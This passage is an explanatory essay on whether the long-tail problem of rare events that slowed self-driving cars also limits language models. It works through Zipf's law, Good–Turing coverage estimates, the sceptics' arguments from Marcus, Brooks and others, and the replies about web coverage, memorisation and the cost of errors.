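# The long-tail argument: rare events in driving compared with text and code tasks

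## Long tails, edge cases and coverage: the ideas the argument uses

The long-tail argument is a claim about the limits of machine learning. A system that learns from examples does well on situations that resemble them, but the world also produces an enormous number of situations that are each very rare. According to the argument, the system will therefore keep encountering situations it has not learned to handle, however much data its makers collect. Sceptics of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples) made this case against driverless cars from about 2016, and some of them, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, later made it against chatbots.

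For some years, the sceptics looked right about self-driving cars. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, recalled that by 2015 a number of companies had announced that they would mass-produce autonomous vehicles before 2020. In 2022 the two engineers still judged the cars significantly less safe than human drivers. If rare events held cars back, we might ask whether they should have held chatbots back too. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes both systems as statistical guessers, one of the next word and the other of the next steering input. It adds that a bad guess from a chatbot produces nonsense, while a bad guess from a car can kill. Neither observation answers the question, and answering it requires a few terms that people in the field often use loosely.

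### Long tails and heavy tails

A long tail is made up of many kinds of cases that are each rare but together are too common to ignore. The name comes from a graph of the kinds ranked by frequency, where the rare ones form a long, low strip on the right. Liu and Feng complained that the "long-tail challenge" had no clear definition, but wrote that in driving it usually means that cars must cope with a seemingly endless range of improbable but dangerous scenarios.

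Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives some familiar examples from the road in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*: parking chairs, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, the chaos outside schools on the first day of term, and Halloween. Drivers don't meet any of these on most days, but a driver who couldn't handle any of them would soon be in trouble. For text, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point to facts that probably appear in print once, such as a date of death in an obituary or a detail in the notes of a town meeting. There are a great many such facts, though each matters to few people.

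A heavy-tailed distribution is a harder case because its rare kinds hold so much of the total probability that new ones keep appearing even after a great deal of data. Koopman uses "heavy tail" and "long tail" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because longer observation helps much less with a heavy tail. A long tail might consist of a thousand rare kinds, all of which an observer would eventually see.

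Words are the standard example. Zipf's law states that the frequency *n* of a word falls with its rank *r* roughly as

*n* ∝ 1/*r*^α, with α close to 1,

so that the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. Suppose a language had a million words and obeyed the law exactly, with α = 1. Words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 would then make up about 16% of running text. Those between 10,000 and 100,000 would make up another 16%, and so would those between 100,000 and a million, although each word in that last band would turn up less than once in 1.4 million words.

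Real text doesn't follow Zipf's law this neatly. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of digitised books. The best version, which has one adjustable number, was statistically compatible with about 40% of the texts, and the exponent varied from text to text. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* also reports a second, steeper slope for very infrequent words, with an exponent above two, so the arithmetic above overstates the last band, perhaps by a lot.

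The nearest counterpart for roads is a finding about how vehicles behave. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a power law with one or two parameters describes the random variation in the behaviour of both human-driven and autonomous vehicles, especially in the tail. They argue that simulators fail to reproduce realistic collision rates because they neglect such tails. This is a measured long tail, but it doesn't count the kinds of event a road can produce, so its heaviness can't be compared directly with that of Zipf's law.

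### Edge cases and unfamiliar conditions

Koopman argues that an edge case for a learning system is a situation that is missing from, or scarce in, its training data, whether or not people find it unusual. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is familiar to human drivers, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Programming has many such edge cases. For example, a call to a company's in-house software library is routine for the people who work there but an edge case for a model that learned from public code.

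An edge case doesn't need a novel ingredient either. Koopman gives an example that uses only pedestrians, poles and stop signs, all of which any decent training set contains. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The scenes look much alike, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is planted in the ground. Other clues may help, such as a high-visibility vest or a visible construction zone, but the zone might be around a corner.

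Liu and Feng call driving a high-dimensional problem because weather, lighting, road layout and the behaviour of every other road user all vary. The data needed for a reliable result often grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Just ten such features with ten possible values each would produce ten billion combinations.

Text has the same structure, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. Trigram models, which dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind" based only on the words "out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, even though every word in the sentence is common. Widening the window helps, but the data these models need grows exponentially with the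 width. Modern language models get such sentences right without having seen every possible sentence, so the number of combinations can't by itself determine how much data a model needs.

Some edge cases are also out-of-distribution, meaning they come from conditions different from those in the training data. If a company collects driving data only on sunny days, rain is out-of-distribution because it changes both the camera images and how the car responds to its controls. A coding model is in a similar position when a user asks about a library that its maintainers rewrote after the model's training data ended.

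Being out-of-distribution is different from being rare. A dry road made slippery by spilled oil belongs to the dry-weather conditions the company sampled, but it happens so seldom that the sample missed it. Koopman compares this to recording the results of a million Powerball tickets, which would probably include no prize of $1 million or more. More dry-weather driving would eventually include an oil spill, but it would never include rain, because rain is out-of-distribution.

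### Coverage, generalisation and the unseen share

Coverage is the share of cases a system meets in use that also appear in its training data, exactly or in close variants. A self-driving car trained on data from a dry city has high coverage there and lower coverage in a wet one. A language model has high coverage of questions about national capitals, which appear often in its training text, and low coverage of questions about the birthdays of private people.

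"Close variants" is a vague phrase, and statisticians work with a stricter notion that they borrowed from the counting of species. In *On species richness and rarefaction*, coverage is the probability that the next individual belongs to a species already found. What remains is the unseen share, the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet met. One can estimate it from the data already in hand:

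unseen share ≈ (number of kinds met exactly once) / (number of cases met)

This is the Good–Turing estimate. It came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime code-breaking, and Good later published it with Turing's permission, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*. If a log holds a million cases, and 20,000 of them are of kinds that occur only once, there is about a 2% chance that the next case will be of a new kind.

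The cases in a log can be used to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. If 2% of the cases are the only ones of their kind, each of those would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next case is in much the same position, so its chance of being new is about 2%. If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that the *n*th case is new is the sum over all kinds of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once among *n* cases is *n* times that sum.

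The estimate has limits that matter here:

- It gives the probability of something new and leaves the number of unseen kinds open. That number is much harder to pin down. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple methods based on kinds seen once tend to undercount when the population is uneven and the sample small.
- It assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the log. A log of sunny days gives no estimate for rain.
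- Somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. Are the two stop-sign scenes one kind or two?

Kalai and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They proved, for a simplified setting in which facts follow no pattern, that after its first stage of training a model will assert falsehoods at a rate roughly equal to or above the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not apply afterwards, when developers can train the model to admit ignorance or let it search the web. It also depends on the facts being arbitrary, as birthdays are, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues expect few errors in grammar and spelling, where the same patterns recur everywhere, even though most long sentences are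 new.

Generalisation is the correct handling of cases that the training data do not contain. A language model generalises when it makes the verb agree with the subject in a sentence nobody has written before. Koopman gives an example from his own driving. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked off. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. Once he took a second look, what he already knew about dogs was enough to make sense of the scene. Koopman tells this as a story about human drivers, and he doubts that machine learning has the common sense to do the same.

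### Two roads

A worked example shows how these quantities interact. It adapts one that Koopman (2018) used in *Software Risk and Autonomy* to argue that road testing fails when tails are heavy.

Road A has 1,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per million miles. Road B has a million kinds, and each occurs once per billion miles. A car that can handle none of them meets one surprise per 1,000 miles on either road, so nobody could tell the roads apart by the initial rate of trouble. The car then drives 10 million miles on each road while engineers fix the car's handling of every kind of surprise it meets.

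On Road A, each kind of surprise occurs ten times on average. If surprises occur independently, the chance that a given kind has not yet occurred is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. The engineers have therefore repaired almost every kind, and the car now meets an unrepaired surprise once per 22 million miles. On Road B, each kind occurs 0.01 times on average, so the chance that a given kind has not yet occurred is e⁻⁰·⁰¹, or about 0.99. The engineers have made nearly 10,000 repairs, but the rate of surprises has fallen only from one per 1,000 miles to one per 1,010.

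So far, each repair fixes only one kind. Suppose the million kinds on Road B fall into 1,000 families of 1,000, and repairing one kind also repairs the other 999 in its family. The car now meets each family once per million miles, and Road B behaves like Road A.

| | Road A | Road B | Road B, when a repair also fixes 999 related kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of surprise | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000, in 1,000 families |
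| Frequency of each kind | once per million miles | once per billion miles | once per billion miles |
| Surprises at the start | one per 1,000 miles | one per 1,000 miles | one per 1,000 miles |
| Surprises after 10 million miles of repairs | one per 22 million miles | one per 1,010 miles | one per 22 million miles |

When repairs spread less widely, the results fall in between and vary greatly. The car has one surprise per 2,700 miles with families of 100, which is of little use, and one per 148,000 miles with families of 500. In this model, a repair that reaches *g* kinds has the same effect as driving *g* times as many miles, and the benefit grows exponentially with *g*.

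Engineers could tell the two roads apart by applying the Good–Turing estimate to the logs alone. Each log contains about 10,000 surprises, counting those that recur after repair. Almost none of the surprises on Road A belong to a kind that appears only once, while about 9,900 of those on Road B do, so the next surprise on Road B has a 99% probability of being a new kind. But if the engineers kept counting all million kinds separately, they would get the same 99% whether or not their repairs carried over to related kinds. The estimate predicts failures only when each "kind" covers the same range of cases as one repair fixes, and finding that range requires testing the repaired car on cases related to those it has already met.

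The roads in this example are simpler than real ones. Every repair works, whereas Koopman notes that retraining on an edge case sometimes fails to cure it. All the kinds of surprise on a road are equally frequent and equally harmful, and the families don't overlap. The example still shows where the long-tail argument needs a further premise. Two people can agree that Road B has a million rare kinds of surprise and still differ by a factor of more than 20,000 about how the car will do, because one thinks a repair fixes only the kind that prompted it and the other thinks it fixes related kinds too. We can predict little from the number of rare kinds until we know how far learning spreads between them. Koopman acknowledged in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation would help. Learning one person's birthday teaches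 nothing about anyone else's, while learning a rule of grammar helps with a vast number of sentences at once. Driving and programming presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and we would have to measure to find out where.

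## The view that learned systems fail on rare cases in every domain

The sceptics argued that neural networks hardly generalise to rare cases unlike their training examples, whether those examples show streets or sentences. Because this claim was about neural networks in general, the same people could later apply it to chatbots. They made the argument over about eight years, and their claims became bolder.

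### Parades, snow and New York

*Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (Marcus, 2016), an interview with the website Edge, sets out most of the argument. Marcus was then on leave from New York University to run a company that tried to make machines learn from small amounts of data. He said driverless cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. He recalled a report that Google's big advance of late 2015 was getting its cars to recognise leaves. He said many other things would pose the same problem, because each was too uncommon to supply much data.

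People handle rare situations by reasoning. A driver who has hardly ever seen a parade sees the crowd and waits. Marcus said a self-driving car might do the same, or the crowd might confuse it. He also doubted that a car trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto could handle those in New York.

The parade is merely rare, while New York is out-of-distribution for a car trained in Palo Alto. Marcus concluded from both examples that machine learning works to the extent that new cases resemble the training data, and that nobody can guarantee they will.

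Gary Marcus thought learned systems fail on rare cases in other domains as well as driving. He cited an argument from Noam Chomsky and his mentor, Steven Pinker, that there are infinitely many sentences but only a finite amount of data to learn them from. He also described a Google system that correctly captioned a picture of a dog catching a Frisbee but mistook a street sign with stickers on it for a refrigerator full of food. He thought mistakes matter more in driving, because a driverless car has to be "almost 100 percent correct", while nobody minds if one book recommendation in four is wrong.

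Language even looked like the harder problem at the time. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) listed driving on extremely well-mapped roads among the problems engineers could solve narrowly, but saw no appreciable progress towards machines that could process natural language.

Marcus said that "all of these problems can be solved eventually," but he couldn't tell whether they would take ten years or fifty. If cars and digital assistants were still untrustworthy in ten years, he said, people might give up, and there might be another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. A year later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was similarly cautious in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. He expected driverless cars to replace human drivers within the lifetimes of many of his readers, but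 much later than the industry thought.

### The biggest blow to deep learning

In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski called self-driving "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's fame. He pointed to California's records of how often human drivers had to take over from test cars, which showed that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without help. He also pointed to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its software spent seconds trying to classify what was in front of the car, when it only needed to avoid hitting it.

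His explanation was that a camera image contains an enormous amount of information and the correct driving action contains very little, so a network that learns to map one to the other can easily learn accidental patterns. He didn't expect larger networks to help, because image classifiers had stopped improving much at about 100 times the computing power of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. He wrote that going further would take at least ten times as much data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He did not consider web text as another source.

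Only part of this argument is about the long tail. A car that needs help every ten miles is failing at ordinary driving, so its record isn't evidence of whether rare events would hold back a better car. The part relevant to language models is the claim about data, which depends on where else data might be found.

Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter*, later reported that the essay drew nearly a quarter of a million views in five months, and the press took up the theme. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported that scientists feared a new winter because of self-driving cars. It quoted Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety drivers to intervene over 60% less often each year. The magazine put the actual reduction at 20% in some years and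 in single digits in others. A hundredfold reduction takes about five years at 60% a year, about 21 years at 20%, and about 90 years at 5%. The slower rates would look like a plateau to an investor, even though interventions would still be falling.

### When chatbots were the warning

The journalist Russell Brandom compared cars with chatbots in The Verge on 3 July 2018. He borrowed Marcus's distinction between interpolation and generalisation. A system interpolates when it decides whether a new picture belongs with the thousands already labelled "ocelot", but it has to generalise to recognise an ocelot after seeing only housecats and jaguars, and deep learning was bad at generalising. Brandom described a study in which conventional networks labelled the same polar bear as a baboon, a mongoose or a weasel when the background of a video shifted slightly.

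Marcus gave chatbots as an example of a product that had already failed for this reason. "They're not any good because it's not just a matter of collecting data," he told Brandom. People want a chatbot to respond to what they have just said, and according to Brandom, deep learning "just couldn't make that kind of chat bot". Marcus didn't claim to know whether cars would keep improving, as image search had, or run into the same problem as chatbots. He compared driverless cars to "a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer".

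Sceptics first cited chatbots as an example of failure when arguing about cars, but five years later Marcus was citing cars when arguing about chatbots. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT (in November 2022), which does respond to what people have just said. Chatbots were therefore a less certain example of failure than the sceptics had thought, which is a reason to be wary of treating cars as a settled one. ChatGPT's improvement on earlier chatbots doesn't refute the claim that networks are unreliable far from their training data, since a fluent answer can still be wrong.

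Brandom also described what a stall would look like on the road. If cars couldn't generalise, they would face each strange scenario as if for the first time, and freak accidents would become neither rarer nor less dangerous.

He asked Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, whether a car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never seen one. Ng thought many teams' cars could, at least in a crosswalk. He added that, rather than building AI to solve the pogo stick problem, the industry should work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, ridiculed the second remark, saying that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could end drunk driving today. The first remark was more important because it amounted to a claim that the cars did generalise.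 Ng offered no evidence for it in the article, and Brooks didn't address it.

### Driving as a lower bound

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), Brooks used forecasts for self-driving cars to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board, might arrive. He reasoned that an AGI could certainly drive a car, so it can't arrive before self-driving does. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was by then talking of 30 to 50 years for self-driving. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away, and he thought driving gave only "a very low bound" on the wait.

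The logic is sound if Urmson meant that the technology would take 30 to 50 years to work. A commenter pointed out that Urmson had also predicted small deployments within five years, followed by a rollout over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that those deployments would cover limited areas, while he meant cars that could replace a human driver anywhere.

Even if he was right about Urmson, his conclusion doesn't apply to chatbots, because a language model that never drives can become very good at writing code long before any machine can do everything a person can. Brooks mentioned the long tail only when another reader offered him a ride in a Tesla on Autopilot. He replied that "average case performance does not include edge case performance", and that edge cases were delaying deployment.

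### The rising cost of the next edge case

Starsky Robotics built trucks that drove themselves on the highway, with remote drivers for the first and last mile. In a 2020 post explaining why the company was closing, its chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that the self-driving industry's biggest problem was that supervised machine learning "doesn't live up to the hype" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough*).

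Seltz-Axmacher also explained why progress slows, in a passage that The Truth About Cars' *Starsky Robotics Shuts Down, CEO Says Self-driving Industry Is Losing Steam* (2020) quotes at more length. As a model gets better, new edge cases to train it on become harder to find, so each improvement costs more than the last. For example, over a million miles, engineers get 1,000 failures to study if a truck fails once per 1,000 miles, but only ten if it fails once per 100,000 miles. He concluded that progress follows an S-curve, fast in the middle and flat at the top.

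This account explains well why a company might run out of money before it runs out of edge cases, but it is weaker evidence for a heavy tail. On the imaginary Road B, engineers kept finding new kinds of surprise, whereas if new edge cases were getting scarce, the earlier repairs had presumably been working. Seltz-Axmacher also didn't blame machine learning alone. He attributed Starsky's end to timing "more than anything else", and mentioned investors' declining interest and a trucking recession of about 18 months.

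### From cars to language models

Self-driving companies were still in trouble when chatbots took off. In October, six weeks before ChatGPT came out, Oreskovic (2022) wrote in *A long cold winter is here for self-driving cars* that believers in the technology would eventually be right, but perhaps not for quite a while.

In August 2023, a week after California's regulator allowed the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco, Marcus compared driverless cars to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, he reprinted his 2016 remarks and said that nearly every word still applied. One car had just got stuck in concrete. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," he wrote. He argued that a passenger's safety still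 depended too much on the vagaries of the data and too little on reasoning, and added, "If that doesn't remind you of LLMs, you aren't paying attention." He expected the troubles of driverless cars to recur in automated doctors, automated psychiatrists and all-purpose virtual assistants.

Some of his evidence doesn't fit the argument. Ten of the cars he mentioned had stalled because they lost contact with their control centre, a communications failure that would have stopped them on a familiar street too. He also conceded that snow and rain, which had been two of his main examples, were less of a problem than in 2016. Seven years of work had therefore reduced at least some of the cars' difficulties.

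Marcus was more explicit later that year, after learning how heavily Cruise relied on remote assistance. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he wrote that "we may see similar disappointments in safety-critical applications of LLMs", such as medicine, with humans needed in the loop for a very long time. He also reasoned, as Brooks had, that if true self-driving was this hard after more than $100 billion of investment, hopes of reaching AGI soon were "likely wildly unrealistic".

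By 2024, Brooks was applying the long-tail argument to AI in general. In an interview about generative AI, TechCrunch's *MIT robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks thinks people are vastly overestimating generative AI* (2024), he warned of "a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix". He gave the fullest version of this reasoning in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that engineers must train a system for every one of a million "long tail events" unless it has general capabilities.

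### The trailer and the past tense

The boldest version of the argument is Marcus's *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, published on 1 August 2024. It starts from a Wall Street Journal video about a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. In the video, Koopman explains that a system that hasn't trained on pictures of one may not recognize it, while a person would see that something big was in the road. Marcus argues that the driver needs a general rule, "don't run into big things", and that neural networks have no good way of acquiring rules that general.

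Marcus traced the point to his work with Pinker in the 1990s on how children learn the English past tense. Irregular verbs such as *sing* and *sang* form clusters that a network can learn by similarity. Regular verbs follow a rule, which people apply even to verbs that resemble nothing they know, as in Pinker's example of Yeltsin having "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. The two argued that the mind uses a network for the irregular verbs and a separate rule for the rest. Marcus later found that small, three-layer networks generalised a little but made systematic errors far from their training examples. He attributed these errors to the way networks learn, which he called local, and held that this had stayed true for 30 years.

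This is a better argument than the comparison with cars because it gives a cause for the failures. If networks can't learn rules such as "add *-ed*", fixing one failure will fix only similar cases, and rare cases will remain a problem in any domain that has enough of them. But the experiments Marcus describes used networks far smaller than today's. Researchers have since tested directly whether much larger language models learn such rules.

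A reader of the essay commented that "long tail" would be a better term than "outliers", since outliers might be few. The essay argues that networks fail on cases far from their training data, but it largely assumes that there are enough such cases for the failures to matter much.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers set the argument out formally. Put together from what they wrote, it runs roughly as follows:

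1. On roads, new kinds of unusual situation keep appearing however long a car drives. (Roads)
2. A driverless car has to handle nearly all of them correctly. (Roads)
3. Neural networks are reliable on cases that resemble their training data and unreliable on cases that don't. (Neural networks in general)
4. More data and larger networks won't cure this, because what a network learns from one unusual case helps with few others. (Neural networks in general)
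5. So driverless cars that rely on neural networks will stall before they can replace human drivers. (Conclusion about roads, from 1 to 4)
6. The tasks people give language models are like driving: new kinds of unusual case keep appearing, and the model has to get nearly all of them right. (The step from roads to language)
7. So language models will stall before they can do what their makers promise. (Conclusion about language models, from 3, 4 and 6)

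If premises 3 and 4 are true, they also apply to language models, because they concern all neural networks. Premises 1 and 2 don't carry over in this way, so their counterparts for language, which premise 6 asserts, need a separate argument. Marcus argued for half of premise 6 in 2016 when he said that there are infinitely many sentences. He denied the other half for at least some software, since errors are tolerable in a book recommender. In 2023 he predicted similar disappointments only for safety-critical uses such as medicine, where the demand for near-perfect accuracy is plausible. By August 2024 he had extended the prediction to generative AI as a whole.

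The sceptics also cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence for premise 4, but it supports the premise only if the premise explains the slow progress. A car that needs help every ten miles, a lost connection and a recession in trucking all have other explanations.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The sceptics drew two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The more modest one is that learned systems are less reliable on unusual inputs than on familiar ones. This follows from premise 3 alone, and the overturned trailer and the stickered street sign are both fair evidence for it. People who accept it can still use the systems widely, for instance by limiting where they operate, as Brooks recommends when he writes of putting "boxes around our AI systems".

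The strong conclusion, that progress will stall, also needs premises 4 and 6, and the sceptics usually hedged it. In *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (January 2024) quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Piekniewski had compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to date. A prediction without a date is hard to prove wrong. Marcus hedged much less in 2024, writing beneath his headline that an entire industry "has been built - and will collapse", and in the text that the deflation of the bubble seemed imminent.

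Predicting a collapse also requires a premise about funding. Investors can abandon a technology that is still improving if it improves more slowly than they hoped, as Starsky's investors may have done. They can also keep funding one that has stalled.

If only the modest conclusion is true, systems will always do worse on unusual cases than on familiar ones, but their error rate on both can keep falling. If the strong one is true, errors on unusual cases should stay about as common even as performance on familiar cases improves. A single failure, however absurd, is consistent with both, so distinguishing between them requires a failure rate tracked over several years. For cars, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, says that the key metric will be how often a human has to intervene, and he expects Waymo and Amazon's Zoox to determine whether self-driving succeeds in the United States.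 He was still blaming the long tail in October 2025, however, when FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025) quoted him as saying that driverless cars ran only in "little tiny geographical areas".

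## Three replies: the web covers text, errors cost less there, and driverless cars did arrive

To apply the long-tail argument about driverless cars to chatbots, the sceptics had to assume that unexpected cases arise as steadily in language as on roads, that a language model has to handle nearly all of them, and that driverless cars had stalled. Critics have denied each assumption. People often treat the three replies as one, but someone could accept one while rejecting the other two.

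### The web already contains much of the tail

The coverage reply is that a request that looks rare to the person making it may have appeared in some form in the web text a model was trained on, because people have been writing down unusual cases in language and code for decades. For example, a programmer who gets a baffling error message will often find that somebody else has already asked about it online.

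Driving has no archive comparable to the web. Driving logs contain rare events only about as often as they happen, while the web probably overrepresents them, because people tend to write about unusual things and rarely post questions about code that works. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes Drago Anguelov, a vice-president at Waymo, who said in 2021 that the company's cars could learn from the many people driving around them. He added that handling cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem.

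In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the coverage reply with François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and a prominent sceptic about language models. Patel said the models' advantage is that "they do get to see everything", and asked why they should also have to cope with what they haven't seen.

Chollet had already granted part of this. In February 2024 he wrote, "Memorization works, as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty," a remark Simon Willison reposted on his weblog. *LLMs won't lead to AGI* quotes him describing current AI as very weak generalisation combined with a "dense sampling of everything it might ever be faced with". If that's right, chatbots could succeed where cars struggle even though both generalise badly.

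Chollet told Patel that this would never be enough, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world changes every day. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because coverage depends on how often people ask for each thing. A model could have seen most of what people request even if it had seen almost none of the possible tasks. Change is a more serious problem. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a language model can't learn about something new until people have written about it often enough for it to enter the training data.

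### What a single example is worth

Much of the tail appears in the training data only once or twice. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) derives how much such examples can help.

He treats a category such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, which might be different species or camera angles, with a long tail of frequencies. In a dataset of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. A few of these have a frequency of around 1/*n* and a fair chance of appearing again. Others are so rare that they will probably never recur. A learning algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example. If it ignores all the one-offs, it loses accuracy on the uncommon subpopulations that do recur, which together make up a substantial share of future cases. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise every one-off, including the extremely rare ones and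 even some examples with the wrong label.

Feldman defines the memorisation of example *i* as

mem(*i*) = Pr(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − Pr(correct on *i* after training without *i*).

A high value means the model couldn't have inferred the answer from the rest of the data. Birthdays would score high, while the spelling of a regular plural would score low.

He gives a numerical example in which 50,000 kinds follow Zipf's law and the algorithm sees 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind, and an algorithm that doesn't fit its data well does about seven percentage points worse than the best possible algorithm.

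By the Good–Turing estimate, the unseen share is then also about 17%. Memorisation can't help with unseen kinds, but more data can. With ten times as many samples from the same 50,000 kinds, the chance that the next case is a new kind would fall to about 2.4%, and with a hundred times as many, or five million, to about one in 700,000. Defenders of the coverage reply hope the web has done this for text. But the result depends on the tail ending. If there were 50 million kinds, five million samples would still leave about a 25% chance that the next case was new.

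Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on standard image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Removing the memorised examples from the training data made networks significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs in which a memorised training picture helped the network with a very similar test picture. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first such test on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the language results as support for the theory, but says it is unclear how closely typical datasets resemble the settings used to prove that memorisation is necessary.

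The theory isn't specific to text. A network that learns to recognise buses also benefits from a single picture of an odd bus. The theory therefore favours language models only if the web covers the rare cases in text and code more fully than driving logs cover the rare cases on the road.

Single examples would be much more useful if a model could combine them. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results was accurate even on combinations it had never seen, while one that processed all three images together did significantly worse. The researchers then added characters that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks that could combine digits and had memorised these characters gave correct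 answers when two of the characters appeared in the same test case.

Addition is an easy test because a 9 contributes nine regardless of what is next to it. A driving system that had memorised people, poles and stop signs separately could still confuse Koopman's two stop-sign scenes.

Coverage may also be only part of why language models work. In 2024 Chollet's evidence against them was ARC, a set of grid puzzles that he designed to be unlike anything online. Patel mentioned an entry that had scored 35%, and Chollet said it would have scored 1% or 2% without retraining itself on each puzzle. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* later reported his view that a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model matched human performance on ARC. If the puzzles were unfamiliar, coverage can't explain that score. But Chollet had warned that someone might get a high score by training a model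 on millions of similar puzzles, which he would still call memorisation.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

The reply that errors are less serious in text and code doesn't depend on how well the web covers rare cases. Even if the tail of text were as heavy as the tail of driving, and models failed in it just as often, people could still use the models widely as long as they could spot a wrong answer and ask again.

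This reply starts from a contrast Cummings drew between a chatbot's nonsense and a fatal crash, but she didn't reach the reply's conclusion. By 2023 she had counted at least 25 deaths linked to vehicle automation. She also described a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus. The robotaxi's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the lidar readings (distances measured by laser) that showed the true position. She expected language models to fail in the same way when the world doesn't match their training data.

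In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that people who expected the need for reliability to hold back AI in general were reading too much into the single example of driving. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the most important part is avoiding mistakes in the rare hard moments. Software engineers can write tests and think about their code, and they don't have to make a long series of snap judgements with no chance to check them. He thought it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to be as much of an obstacle in software as in driving.

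We can write the disagreement as a sum over kinds of case:

expected harm per case = Σ *f*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of cases that are of kind *i*, *q*ᵢ is the chance that the system mishandles one, and *c*ᵢ is the average harm when it does. The long-tail argument is mostly about *f* and *q*. Better coverage lowers *q*, while tests, retries and human review lower *c* without improving the model.

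Suppose that a coding model mishandles one request in 2,000 and a self-driving system mishandles one mile in 2,000. A programmer who makes 200 requests a week then gets one bad result every ten weeks. If her tests catch nine in ten bad results, at $20 of her time each, and the one they miss costs $2,000 to fix, the average cost is $218 per bad result, or about 11 cents per request.

A fleet drives two million miles and mishandles 1,000 events each week. If 999 of those events hold up traffic, at a cost of $50 each, and one injures somebody, at a cost of $1 million, the harm comes to about 52 cents per mile.

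| | One programmer | A million programmers | The fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases per week | 200 | 200 million | 2 million |
| Mishandled cases per week | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm per case | 11 cents | 11 cents | 52 cents |
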